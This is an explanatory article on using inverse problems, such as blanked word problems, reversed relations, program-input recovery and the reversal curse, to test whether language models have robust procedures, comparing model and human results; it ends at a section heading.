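# Inverse problems as a test of whether a language model's ability is robust

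## What an inverse problem is and why it is used as a test

An inverse problem starts from a result and asks what produced it, while a forward problem goes from cause to effect. In the sciences, the result is usually a measurement. Radiologists reconstruct the inside of a body from the X-rays that came through it, and geophysicists work out the density of the ground from small differences in gravity. Researchers who study language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece) use inverse problems for a different purpose. They already know both the cause and the result, and they give the model the inverse problem to learn what sort of ability lies behind its correct answers.

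In one school problem, a bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 47 rolls, and the student must find how many remain. Six times 12 is 72, and 72 minus 47 is 25. The inverse problem gives this answer and leaves out one of the original numbers. The bakery bakes 6 trays with the same number of rolls on each, sells 47 rolls, and has 25 left, and the student must find how many rolls each tray holds. Adding 47 to 25 gives 72, and dividing 72 by 6 gives 12.

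One equation covers both versions. With t trays, r rolls on each, s rolls sold and l rolls left over,

t × r − s = l.

The solver must find l from t, r and s in the original question, and r from t, s and l in the blanked one. Someone who knows the equation, and doesn't just remember the bakery problem, should be able to do both. The blanked question takes a little more work, because the solver has to undo the subtraction and then the multiplication, but it requires no new facts about bakeries. Even a solver who cannot rearrange an equation could try 10, 11 and 12 as values of r in the original calculation until the result was 25.

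### The forward map and its inverse

Write f for the rule that turns an input x into an output y. With 6 trays and 47 sales fixed, the bakery's rule is f(r) = 6r − 47, and f(12) = 25. The forward task supplies x and asks for f(x). The inverse task supplies y and asks for a member of the set

f⁻¹(y) = { x : f(x) = y }.

Each member of that set is a preimage of y. In the bakery problem, 25 has exactly one preimage, but under squaring, 9 has two, 3 and −3, and −9 has none among the real numbers. When an output has several preimages, any of them answers the inverse question unless the wording rules some out.

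Which direction is called "forward" is partly a convention. Each problem's givens include the other's solution, and mathematicians have tended to call the one they had studied longer "direct". For a word problem or a computer program, forward means the usual direction, from the given facts or input to the answer. In an experiment that teaches a model new facts, it means the order in which the experiment presents them.

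### Two explanations of a correct answer

A model that answers "25" to the original bakery question may have a procedure, a reusable method or rule that yields correct answers when the form, numbers and names change. Or it may have only a surface mapping, a learned link from the form of a question to an answer, which fails when the form changes but the content does not. Training text contains many worked school problems, so a correct answer alone does not show which one the model has.

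A model that maps a riddle's surface wording to a memorized answer may fail when the riddle is changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares well-known riddles with altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applies. It estimates memorization by how much of each original riddle nine models can complete from the first 40% of its words. A one-standard-deviation increase in that score was associated with 1.43 times the odds of a correct answer on the originals, but 0.76 times the odds on the altered versions. These are correlations across models and riddles, but their opposite directions are what one would expect if a memorized answer helps with the original wording and interferes with the altered wording.

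A surface mapping can be more general than a memorized answer. For example, a model might have learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. That rule still works when 6 trays become 8 or rolls become bricks, so a test with fresh numbers and names would not expose it. The blanked bakery problem would, because its numbers come in the order 6, 47, 25, and the rule gives the wrong answer of 6 × 47 − 25 = 257 rolls per tray.

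So the two explanations make different predictions. If the model has the procedure, its accuracy on the inverse task should stay close to its accuracy on the forward task, less whatever the extra steps of undoing cost. If it has a surface mapping, its accuracy should collapse, with answers like 257, unless training also supplied enough inverted problems for a separate mapping to form. (That "unless", and the cost of the extra steps, are why a gap between the directions needs careful reading.)

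Inverse problems are also easy to make and check. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) made them from three existing collections of school mathematics problems by blanking one quantity in each question. The blanked quantity is the new answer, so nobody has to work it out. A proposed answer can be checked by putting it into the blank and seeing whether the forward calculation gives the stated result.

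### Six operations with overlapping names

Papers on this subject use the terms "backward reasoning", "reverse thinking" and "reversal" for at least six different operations. The operations differ in what the model is given, how many answers are correct, and whether the necessary facts are in the prompt or have to come from the model's memory.

The bakery example swaps a known quantity with an unknown one. Deb and colleagues define a backward word problem as a question with one numerical quantity replaced by a blank, paired with the answer to the original question. The quantity can be a numeral or a word such as "half". Exactly one value fits the blank, and the problem text contains everything needed to find it.

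Another operation is to ask for the inverse of a relation. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition, in which the inverse R⁻¹ of a relation R holds between x and y exactly when R holds between y and x. "Part of" and "has part", for example, are inverses. One of their test sentences mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model must name the relation from one man to the other, and then the relation with the two names exchanged. Family words such as "father" and "son" fit the definition only loosely, since a father's child may be a daughter. Efeoglu and Paschke allow for this by treating "father" and "mother" as gender-specific cases of the broader relation "parent".

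Inverting a relation usually means changing the relation as well as swapping the two things it connects. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, count a reversal as valid only if it leads from "A R B" to "B R⁻¹ A", where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. For example, "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" becomes "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith". The best-known label in the field suggests a simple swap. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave that name to the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions whose answer is A when given B. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) notes that going from "A is B" to "B is A" is the special case of a symmetric relation, one that is its own inverse, like "friend of". In ordinary language, a swap can change the meaning even when the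 relation seems symmetric, so a model that accepts every swap also makes a mistake. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example that calling a mental illness the same as a physical illness means something different from calling a physical illness the same as a mental illness.

Order reversal means asking for the item that came first in the training text when given the item that came second. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tests this with 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. The model is given one line and must produce the next or the preceding one. The task involves no equation to rearrange, but a person who understands "preceding" may still be stuck, much as people who know the alphabet need a moment to say which letter comes before R.

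Order and relation can vary independently, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, built an experiment on that fact. Suppose a model has read "A is the father of B" and nothing else about the pair. Four questions are then possible:

| Relation word in the question | Given A, asks for B (order of the training text) | Given B, asks for A (reversed order) |
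|---|---|---|
| father | A is the father of whom? | Who is the father of B? |
| son | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of whom? |

Suppose a model is trained on the statement "A is the father of B." The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse relation but still leads from A to B, so the order is unchanged. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the original relation and reverses the order. Zhu and colleagues found that, in small models trained on invented families, accuracy depended heavily on the order and hardly at all on whether the question used the original relation or its inverse. If a test changes both at once, its results don't show which change caused a failure.

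Programs give the clearest case of recovering an input. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) sets two tasks for each of 800 short Python functions, predicting the output from the input and finding an input for a given output. One function removes any letters "a" from the end of a string, and then any letters "e" from the end of what remains. Given "xxxxaaee", it finds no "a" at the end, removes the two "e"s and returns "xxxxaa". For the inverse task, the model must find a string that the function turns into "xxxxaa". Infinitely many strings work, including "xxxxaae" and "xxxxaaeee". No input produces an output that ends in "e", because the last step would have removed the "e". The benchmark runs the code and accepts any input that produces the required output. On this function, OpenAI's GPT-4 got the forward task wrong and the inverse task right, so the inverse task is not always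 harder for a model.

In planning, working backward has yet another meaning. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, ask models for the shortest route through a network of numbered points. If the shortest route from 1 to 3 is 1, 5, 2, 3, a model that plans backward first writes 3, 2, 5, 1 and then reverses the list. The prompt gives the start and the goal in both cases, and the same plan is correct, so only the direction of the search changes. Searching backward can even be easier. Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a bedroom at the end of a long, narrow hallway, where there is only one way to go from the bedroom but many from the robot's starting point.

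Backward planning differs from solving the flipped problem, in which the start and goal are swapped. If the original problem is to get from 1 to 3 in a network, the model plans forward from 3 to 1, and reversing that plan solves the original problem. Any one-way connections in the network must be reversed too. In a block-stacking problem, each action must be replaced by its opposite, so "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red".

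The remaining operation goes from a conclusion to a premise, or from an answer to a question. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate result from a worked solution and ask which conditions would lead to it. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) give only an answer and ask for a question that has it. For the answer 488, "What is 500 minus 12?" is one of countless valid questions. GPT-4 gave "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" The correct answer to that question is 77, and GPT-4 also answered 77 when it was given the question.

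Deb and colleagues describe filling in a blank as a special case of abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation for something. Balepur and colleagues reply that it is deduction, because only one value fits, and they reserve "abduction" for writing a question. They have the stronger case on the bakery problem. Given 6 trays, 47 sales and 25 remaining rolls, the missing 12 follows with certainty, so there are no rival explanations to weigh. Writing a question whose answer is 488 has no such constraint, and the model has to choose its own route to the number.

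Grouping different tasks under one name also makes scores harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues test models on 300 "backward" problems. In one third, the knowns and unknowns are exchanged; in another third, the model infers the conditions from an intermediate result; and in the rest, it looks for an error in a worked solution. Looking for an error does not invert anything in the sense of f and f⁻¹. A single accuracy over all 300 problems cannot show which of these tasks a model does well.

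### How the models learn, and how researchers score them

Most current language models are autoregressive: training teaches them to predict each piece of text, or token, from the tokens before it. The probability that such a model gives to a text of L tokens is a product of these predictions,

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

A language model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. The sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", an example from Berglund and colleagues, therefore gives a model practice in predicting the description from the name, but no direct practice in the reverse. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anything the model "remembers" has to come from them.

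Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For inverse tests, experimenters can use it to teach a model invented facts in one order only, so they know which order the model was trained on. They can rarely know this for facts from the open web.

Information is in-context when the prompt supplies it. Whether a model gets information from the prompt or from its weights makes a large difference. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". Blanked word problems, program inputs and route planning all put the necessary facts in the prompt, so a wrong answer suggests trouble with calculation or search. The poem lines have to come from the weights, so a wrong answer may just mean that the model could not retrieve the line from the one it was given. Inverse relations can be tested either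 way. Efeoglu and Paschke include the sentence about the Bohrs in the prompt, while a question about Tereshkova without any accompanying text relies on memory.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. On the bakery problem, it lets the model rearrange the equation or try 10, 11 and 12 in turn. It is less likely to help when the difficulty is recalling a fact. Jeon and colleagues point out that written reasoning can help a model handle evidence it already has, but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve a fact from its weights in the reverse direction. Written reasoning may still help if the model lists the women astronauts it can recall and checks each name in the forward direction.

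Many of these studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text equals the reference answer, usually ignoring minor differences such as capital letters. This works for questions with a single name or number as the answer, but not for an inverse task with many preimages, any of which is correct. Scoring such a task requires running the program or judging the proposed question.

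The basic measurement is the directional gap, which is accuracy on the forward task minus accuracy on the matching inverse task. On the Chinese poems, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the next line 82.7% of the time and the preceding line 34.3% of the time, a gap of 48.4 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, as Balepur and colleagues found when they tested 16 models on both answering questions and writing them. The models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them when the answer was a name or other text, but much worse when it was a number.

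## What a gap between the two directions can and cannot show

Suppose a model solves the original bakery problem and fails the blanked one. The failure counts against the idea that the model has a procedure, but only if a model that does have one would have been less likely to fail. The ratio that matters is

P(inverse failure | surface mapping) ÷ P(inverse failure | procedure).

Each term is the probability that a model that solved the forward task fails the inverse one, if the explanation after the bar is true. The ratio of the two terms is called a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds between the two explanations before the failure by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

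This table gives invented probabilities for two cases, one where the inverse is about as easy as the forward task and one where the inverse is hard for anyone.

| Invented case | P(failure \| surface mapping) | P(failure \| procedure) | How strongly a failure favors surface mapping | How strongly a success favors procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inverse | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 | 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 |
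| Hard inverse | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.09 | 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5 |

Someone who starts at even odds should give surface mapping a probability of 90% after a failure on the easy inverse, but only 52% after a failure on the hard one. A success on the hard inverse, however, raises the probability of a procedure from 50% to 83%. That figure depends heavily on the 2% chance that a surface mapping succeeds. If lucky guesses raise that chance to 8%, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25.

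The probabilities also differ from one question to the next, even within a single problem. The surface mapping "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third" gives the wrong answer, 257, when the blank is the number of rolls per tray. But it gives the right answer when the blank is the number of rolls sold. The bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls and has 25 left, and the mapping gives 6 × 12 − 25 = 47. This second question is a valid inverse problem, but it can't be used to distinguish the mapping from a procedure.

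Several failures can share a cause, so their evidence can't be multiplied as if they were independent observations. Ten failures on easy inverses would give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, if each had its own cause, but they provide little more evidence than one failure if the same odd phrase in the prompt caused them all.

A model could also have a complete forward procedure but no inverse method, a possibility that the two explanations leave out. A spreadsheet with the bakery's formula, for example, gives the right number of remaining rolls for any number of trays, rolls per tray and rolls sold, but it cannot work back to the rolls per tray. If a model is like this, its failure on inverse problems is evidence that it lacks an inverse method, but does not make its forward answers less trustworthy.

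### Counting pairs

Two accuracy figures hide most of what a paired test can reveal. Here are invented results for 100 problems, each set in both directions:

| | Inverse right | Inverse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Forward wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Forward accuracy is 80%, inverse accuracy is 50%, and the directional gap is 30 percentage points. Conditional inverse accuracy, which counts only the problems that the model solved forward, is 45 ÷ 80, or about 56%. If success in the two directions were independent, we would expect 0.80 × 0.50 × 100 = 40 pairs to be right both ways. The table has 45, so success in one direction is weakly correlated with success in the other.

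Yule's Q puts that link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) uses it to compare forward and backward recall in people. Q is the product of the two cells where the outcomes agree minus the product of the two where they differ, divided by the sum of the two products. Here Q is (45 × 15 − 35 × 5) ÷ (45 × 15 + 35 × 5), or about 0.59.

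The gap depends only on the cells where the outcomes differ (35 − 5 = 30). It can't exceed forward accuracy, so it is misleading for weak models. A model that solves 8% of the forward problems and none of the inverses has a gap of only 8 points, even though it failed the inverse of every problem it solved.

Real results show the same distortion. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Deb and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the forward problems and 38.6% of the backward ones, while Meta's LLaMa-2-70B solved 37.0% and 6.8%. GPT-4's gap is much larger, at 54.2 points against 30.2. But if both directions cover the same problems, GPT-4 also has the higher conditional inverse accuracy, meaning that it solved backward a larger share of the problems it had solved forward. LLaMa-2 solved at most 6.8% of the problems both ways, so its conditional inverse accuracy is at most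 6.8 ÷ 37.0, or about 18%. GPT-4 failed only 7.2% of the forward problems, so it must have solved at least 38.6 − 7.2, or 31.4%, both ways. Its conditional inverse accuracy is therefore at least 31.4 ÷ 92.8, or about 34%.

Conditional inverse accuracy has its own weaknesses. It compares models on different problems, because each model is scored only on the inverses of problems it solved, and a weak model's set will lean towards the easy ones. The sample can also become tiny, since a model with 8% forward accuracy on 100 problems leaves only eight pairs.

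### Why a model with a procedure might still fail

Many functions are easier to run than to undo. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a minute on paper and gives 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 who tries dividing it by each prime in order reaches 89 on the 24th attempt. With two 50-digit primes, long multiplication needs about 2,500 products of single digits, while trying every whole number as a divisor would take at least 10⁴⁹ divisions. Far better factoring methods exist, but they still take much more work than multiplying. A person can therefore understand multiplication and still fail to factor a 100-digit number.

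The difference can be as large as one likes, as Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, show with a short construction. Start with any calculation A, however hard, that turns x into z. Let B return its input together with the result, so that B(x) = (x, A(x)). Undoing B is trivial, because the input is sitting in the output:

C(x, z) = x, where z = A(x).

Now make C the forward task. Running it means keeping the first item and dropping the second. Its inverse starts from x alone and has to supply the matching z, which means carrying out A, with all its difficulty. (The condition z = A(x) is essential. If C accepted any z, then any z would do as an answer and the inverse would be trivial too.)

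For some choices of A, no program can compute the inverse in general. Maveli and colleagues use a variant of the Post correspondence problem, in which x is a pair of equally long lists of strings and z is a sequence of positions for which the strings from each list join into the same text. For the lists (a, ab, bba) and (baa, aa, bb), the positions 3, 2, 3, 1 give "bbaabbbaa" from both. Checking this takes seconds, but no algorithm can determine, for every pair of lists, whether such a sequence exists. So a program C that checks z and returns x is a few lines long, and a model could understand every line and still have no general method for the inverse.

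Maveli and colleagues' benchmark uses lossless compression, in which an encoder turns a text into a compact code and a decoder restores it exactly, so a workable inverse always exists. The models received one of the two programs and had to either run it or undo it. One of the methods, arithmetic coding, turns a whole text into a single number between 0 and 1, along with a count of each symbol. The figures below are for QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason in writing. An item counts as solved if at least one of five attempts was right.

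| Program supplied | Running it (forward) | Undoing it (inverse) | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 27.6% | 2.9% | 24.7 points |
| Decoder | 2.3% | 41.6% | −39.3 points |

Running the encoder and inverting the decoder are the same task, turning text into a number, and QwQ was much better at this than at the reverse, whichever program it was given. The sign of the gap therefore depends on which program the experimenter calls forward. The gap here mostly reflects the model's difficulty with decoding.

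Scoring may have widened the difference. The number can be off by up to 0.001, but the restored text, which can run to several hundred characters, must match exactly except for capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. A single wrong character therefore makes the answer a failure. On run-length encoding, which replaces "aaab" with "a three times, b once", Codestral 22B decoded only 11.6% of the texts exactly, although its answers were on average 71.3% similar to the correct texts by a measure based on character edits.

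When several inputs give the same output, the comparison between the two directions can be distorted either way. Scoring against a single reference answer marks other correct answers wrong, but accepting every valid input can make the inverse task easier than the forward one. For example, if a function returns the last digit of a number's square, any number ending in 4 or 6 gives 6, so a random guess at the input is right one time in five.

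Unequal practice may also contribute to a gap. People write far more word problems that ask for the result than problems that supply it, so a model trained on their text has seen more of the first kind. Deb and colleagues suggest that the backward task may be harder in itself or that models may have seen less of it, but we can't separate these explanations using the accuracy figures alone. If a model had learned only a surface mapping, we would expect its performance to depend heavily on practice. But practice also makes real skills faster and more reliable, so this dependence can be misleading. Kahana reviews an example from the psychologist Nancy Waugh, whose subjects learned a list of word pairs thoroughly and then practiced recalling the second word from the first. They got faster over the first five or six rounds, but slowed to nearly their original speed when Waugh switched the direction.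 Waugh interpreted this to mean that the memory itself may work equally well in both directions, while the practiced act of recalling it does not.

Wording is the easiest confound to overlook. A question with a blank in the middle, followed by the answer to a different question, is odd to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 14.5% of the backward problems in one of Deb and colleagues' collections in that form, and 71.7% when the prompt first had it restate the problem with x in place of the blank. Wording affects children too. In *Reversible Reasoning in Multiplicative Situations*, Ramful (2009) told a boy named Cole that bar A weighs 7 pounds, which is 5 times as much as bar B, and asked for the weight of bar B. Cole multiplied and got 35. When Ramful read the problem again, stressing "5 times as much", Cole said, "Just divide by 5".

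Most of these confounds raise P(inverse failure | procedure), though accepting many preimages can lower it. A good test has to control or measure them. *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004), a study of algebra students, includes an inverse problem about a waiter named Ted, who multiplies his hourly wage by 6 hours, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90. In the matching forward problem, Ted takes the $81.90, subtracts the $66 and divides by 6. Both problems ask for the wage, need the same subtraction and division, and have the answer $2.65, so if students do worse on the inverse version, harder arithmetic cannot be the reason.

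### Solving an inverse by guess-and-check

Success on the inverse problem needs the same careful interpretation, because a model that can only run the forward calculation may still solve it by trying candidates, like the solver who tests 10, 11 and 12 rolls per tray.

Koedinger and Nathan reproduce a student's work on a problem of this kind, which asks for the number that gives 2.81 when multiplied by 0.37 and increased by 0.22. The student appears to have tried 2, which gives 0.96, and then 5, which gives 2.07. She started on 6, abandoned it, and found that 7 works. Another student had to find the number that gives 26.50 after subtracting 64 and dividing by 3. This student multiplied 26.50 by 3 and added 64 to get 143.50, a method Koedinger and Nathan call "unwinding". A grader who checked only the answers would mark both students right, but only the second used an inverse method.

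The method students used depended on the form of the problem. They unwound half of the inverse problems written as stories. When the same relations were written as bare sentences about "some number", they unwound 22% of the problems and guessed and tested on 23%.

Ramful treats guess-and-check as a fallback for students who fail to reverse a relation, and notes that it takes more calculation. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who introduced the idea of reversible thought, also distinguished reversibility from other ways of reaching the right answer. If 2 pieces of candy cost 8 cents, a child can find the price of 6 by counting up through 4 for 16 cents to 6 for 24. Piaget did not count that as reversibility, because the child never uses the inverse of an operation.

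Language models can do the same thing on instruction. In Deb and colleagues' Check your Work method, the model proposes a value for the blank, solves the completed problem forward, compares the result with the given answer and tries again if they differ. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the collection just mentioned from 71.7% to 84.8%. The extra 13 points come from forward calculation and repeated attempts, so they are not evidence of a better inverse method.

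Making the range of possible answers larger is a weak safeguard against trial and error if each wrong guess shows whether to go higher or lower. This happens in the bakery problem, where more rolls per tray always means more rolls left over, so a solver who halves the range each time can search 1,000 candidates in ten trials. A function whose output jumps about gives no such hints, so the number of candidates matters (planning benchmarks can compare a model's success with the amount of computation a blind search would need). The model's written working, if provided, also helps to identify trial and error, since a list of trials looks quite different from a rearranged equation.

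Solving an inverse problem by guess-and-check is still decent evidence that a model has a forward procedure, though almost no evidence that it has an inverse one. To check its guesses, the model has to run the forward calculation correctly on inputs it was not given, and a memorized answer to the original question would not help with that.

### What happens once models train on inverse problems

Inverse problems lose much of their value as a test once training supplies surface mappings for them too.

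For the bakery problem, a model that sees enough blanked problems could learn just one more rule, "add the last two numbers and divide by the first". With 6 trays, 47 sales and 25 rolls left, this correctly gives (47 + 25) ÷ 6 = 12 rolls per tray. If the number of trays is blank instead, it correctly gives (47 + 25) ÷ 12 = 6. Together with "multiply the first two and subtract the third", this rule covers the original problem and all three of its inverses. The model only has to learn which rule goes with which form of question. Changing the numbers and names would not reveal that the model is relying on these rules, but changing the order of the sentences might.

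Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such training lowers P(failure | surface mapping) on the easy inverse from 0.90 to 0.20 and leaves P(failure | procedure) at 0.10. The likelihood ratio in favor of a procedure after a success then drops from 9 to 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, which moves someone at even odds to 53%. After a failure, the ratio in favor of surface mapping is now only 2.

Maveli and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on step-by-step explanations of program runs, with 87 to 98 explanations for each compression method, made from the benchmark's own pool of inputs. Accuracy at undoing the encoder rose from 61.2% to 86.0% for run-length encoding, and from 15.4% to 62.5% for a method that builds up a dictionary of repeated strings. For arithmetic coding it reached only 23.1%. Maveli and colleagues think the model overfitted to the surface form of the explanations and did not learn the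 rules that make the programs reversible. The uneven results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that arithmetic decoding is hard. Either way, the 86% is weaker evidence that the model has an inverse procedure than the same score without this training would have been.

The questions in a published benchmark, and imitations of them, can end up in later training data. A new model's high score on an old set of inverse problems may therefore be weaker evidence of robust ability than a lower score was when the set first appeared.

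### Whether people show the same gap

If a directional gap disproved understanding, it should disprove it in people too. Psychologists have looked for such a gap in people since the nineteenth century, mostly with paired associates, where a person studies pairs of words such as ABSENCE–HOLLOW and then has to recall one word when shown the other. One view is that study creates two separate links, from A to B and from B to A, which can differ in strength. In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued instead for associative symmetry, the view that people store the pair as a single unit, which they can recall from either word.

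According to Kahana's review, most experiments with ordinary word pairs show little or no difference between the directions. In Kahana's own experiment, 15 students recalled 56.9% of the words forward and 56.5% backward. But equal averages don't show whether a person recalls the same pairs in both directions. Someone who recalls half the pairs in each direction has a gap of zero whether the two halves are identical or overlap only by chance.

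So Kahana tested every pair twice, some in the same direction and some in opposite directions. Even a repeat of the identical question produces some disagreement, because attention wanders, and the same-direction pairs show how much. Yule's Q averaged 0.88 for tests in the same direction and 0.91 for tests in opposite directions. Turning the question round cost no consistency. (The same control would suit a language model, which also gives different answers to one question on different occasions.)

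Aenugu and Huber (2021) reanalyzed the data in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model* and found weaker support for symmetry than there had seemed to be. Rizzuto and Kahana had fitted a simulated memory to each student's results. A version that also learned from the first test fitted no better, so they based their conclusions on the version without that learning. Aenugu and Huber changed several features of the simulation and compared the two versions again. Without learning from the first test, the correlation between forward and backward learning averaged 0.94. With it, the simulation matched the results considerably better and the correlation fell to about 0.45, with values near zero for some students. Students were also faster on a second test after a correct first one, but only if both tests ran in the same direction.

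People's memory for word pairs is more directional when the words are related in meaning. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested people on each pair repeatedly, switching direction each time and showing the correct answer after each attempt. With unrelated words, such as "baker" and "mountain", practice in one direction helped in the other. In their second experiment, accuracy on these pairs rose by 24 points from the first test to the second. With related words, such as "teacher" and "classroom", it rose by a statistically insignificant 3 points, and then by 9 points on the third test, which went back to the original direction. People know much more about teachers and classrooms than about bakers on mountains, so separate links in the two directions can hardly be a sign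 of ignorance.

Even so, people often learn the reverse direction without being trained on it. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that nearly all earlier demonstrations had accidentally trained the reverse direction or shown both items at once. They removed both flaws, and their participants still showed robust symmetry.

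Where people do show a gap, the cause is often something other than the order of study. In studies that Kahana reviews, nouns were better cues for adjectives than adjectives were for nouns, whichever word came first. Asch and Ebenholtz pointed to unequal practice as another cause. In many older experiments, learners had to say B each time they saw A, so they practiced producing B but not A. Training an autoregressive model on "A is B" gives it much the same unequal practice.

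School mathematics is a better comparison than word pairs, which are arbitrary and offer little to understand. In Koedinger and Nathan's first study, 76 students solved 66% of the forward problems and 52% of the inverse ones, a gap of 14 points. In the second, 171 students solved 72% and 49%, a gap of 23 points. The problems were balanced for the arithmetic they required. Whether a problem was a story or an equation made an even bigger difference than its direction. Students solved 66% of the stories and 43% of the equations in the first study, and 70% and 42% in the second.

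Whether students can solve an inverse problem also depends on the numbers in it. Ramful interviewed six above-average students in grades 6 to 8 and found that they could often reverse a multiplication when the numbers divided neatly. When a problem contained fractions, or numbers with no common factor, the same students often failed to see that division would undo the multiplication. Ramful's earlier case study with John Olive, *Reversibility of thought* (2008), found that the numbers affected two eighth-graders in the same way. These students are more naturally described as having a forward procedure whose inverse they could find only under favorable conditions than as understanding multiplication for some numbers and not for others. A gap between a model's forward and inverse performance can mean the same.

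Ramful also describes asking about 120 trainee teachers to shade three more squares in a four-by-four grid so that the pattern would look the same after every quarter turn. More than 90% could not do it, although students found it easier to state the symmetry of a finished figure. The trainees presumably knew what rotational symmetry was, but most could not use that knowledge to build a symmetric figure.

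## Experiments that teach a fact in one direction and ask for the other

A model that correctly names Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may have been trained on that fact in both orders, name first and description first. Experimenters rule this out by inventing people, training a model on sentences about them in one order, and then asking questions in both orders. If the model answers the reversed questions better than chance, it must have derived the answers from the order it was taught.

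The design also removes several confounds that make results on other inverse problems hard to interpret. The description "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" fits one invented person, so the reversed question has one right answer, and finding it takes no arithmetic. Unequal practice in the two directions confounds the comparison on school problems, but here the experimenter varies it deliberately.

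### Thirty invented facts in each order

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then divided the pairs at random into three sets of 30 facts. In one set, every sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, and was used only for training, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

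Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on these documents and then tested each fact with ten wordings that had not appeared in training. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these exact-match scores:

| Order of the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

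The most telling comparison is between 96.7% and 0.0%. Both scores come from questions that give a description and ask for a name. The model answered nearly all of them when training had put the description first, and none when training had put the name first. So neither the wording of the question nor the difficulty of producing an invented name can explain the failure. (The 50.0% is low partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

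A model that scores zero may still have learned something, because training might have made the right name more probable without making it the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the description from each of the 30 name-first facts and comparing the probability of the right name with that of a wrong name chosen at random from the training data. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In one of the largest models, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the random ones, which corresponds to about 1 chance in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000.

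The random names scored slightly higher in 11 of the 12 models. This may be noise, since all the models trained on the same few facts. But if some of the random names came from the sets where names followed descriptions, the models had been trained to produce those names in that position, so a small advantage would be expected.

Another of their experiments keeps the test question fixed and changes only the order of the training text. The models read instructions for answering certain questions, such as to answer "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favorite childhood book. One version of the instructions put the question before the answer, and the other reversed that order. Each version covered 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of these, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer, so the models had many examples of such instructions being followed. The models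 were then tested on the other 100 pairs.

Meta's Llama-1 models, in three sizes, answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly after training on question-first instructions, but less than 7% after training on answer-first instructions. Even those few correct answers were probably luck, because the answers suit their questions in meaning, so a model that gives any suitable answer from its training will sometimes be right. This experiment leaves fewer alternative explanations than the one with celebrities, because both groups of models had the same test questions and correct answers, and the models did not learn to use an answer-first instruction even from a thousand worked examples.

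Berglund and colleagues then tried to eliminate the failure. Larger models did no better, from 350 million weights to 175 billion. Switching to Llama didn't help, nor did trying 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 model. Including a set of facts in both orders didn't help either. Nor did the 30 paraphrases of each fact, although earlier work had found that paraphrases help models generalize from stated facts. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, or 40,000 documents, the smallest model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the taught order and 0.0% in reverse. Prompt tuning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns only a short string of artificial inputs to place before the text, gave the same result.

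Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a list of failed remedies cannot prove that no remedy exists. The weakest evidence on this list comes from the set of facts presented in both orders, because 30 facts may be too few to teach a model to reverse facts in general.

### The same facts in the prompt

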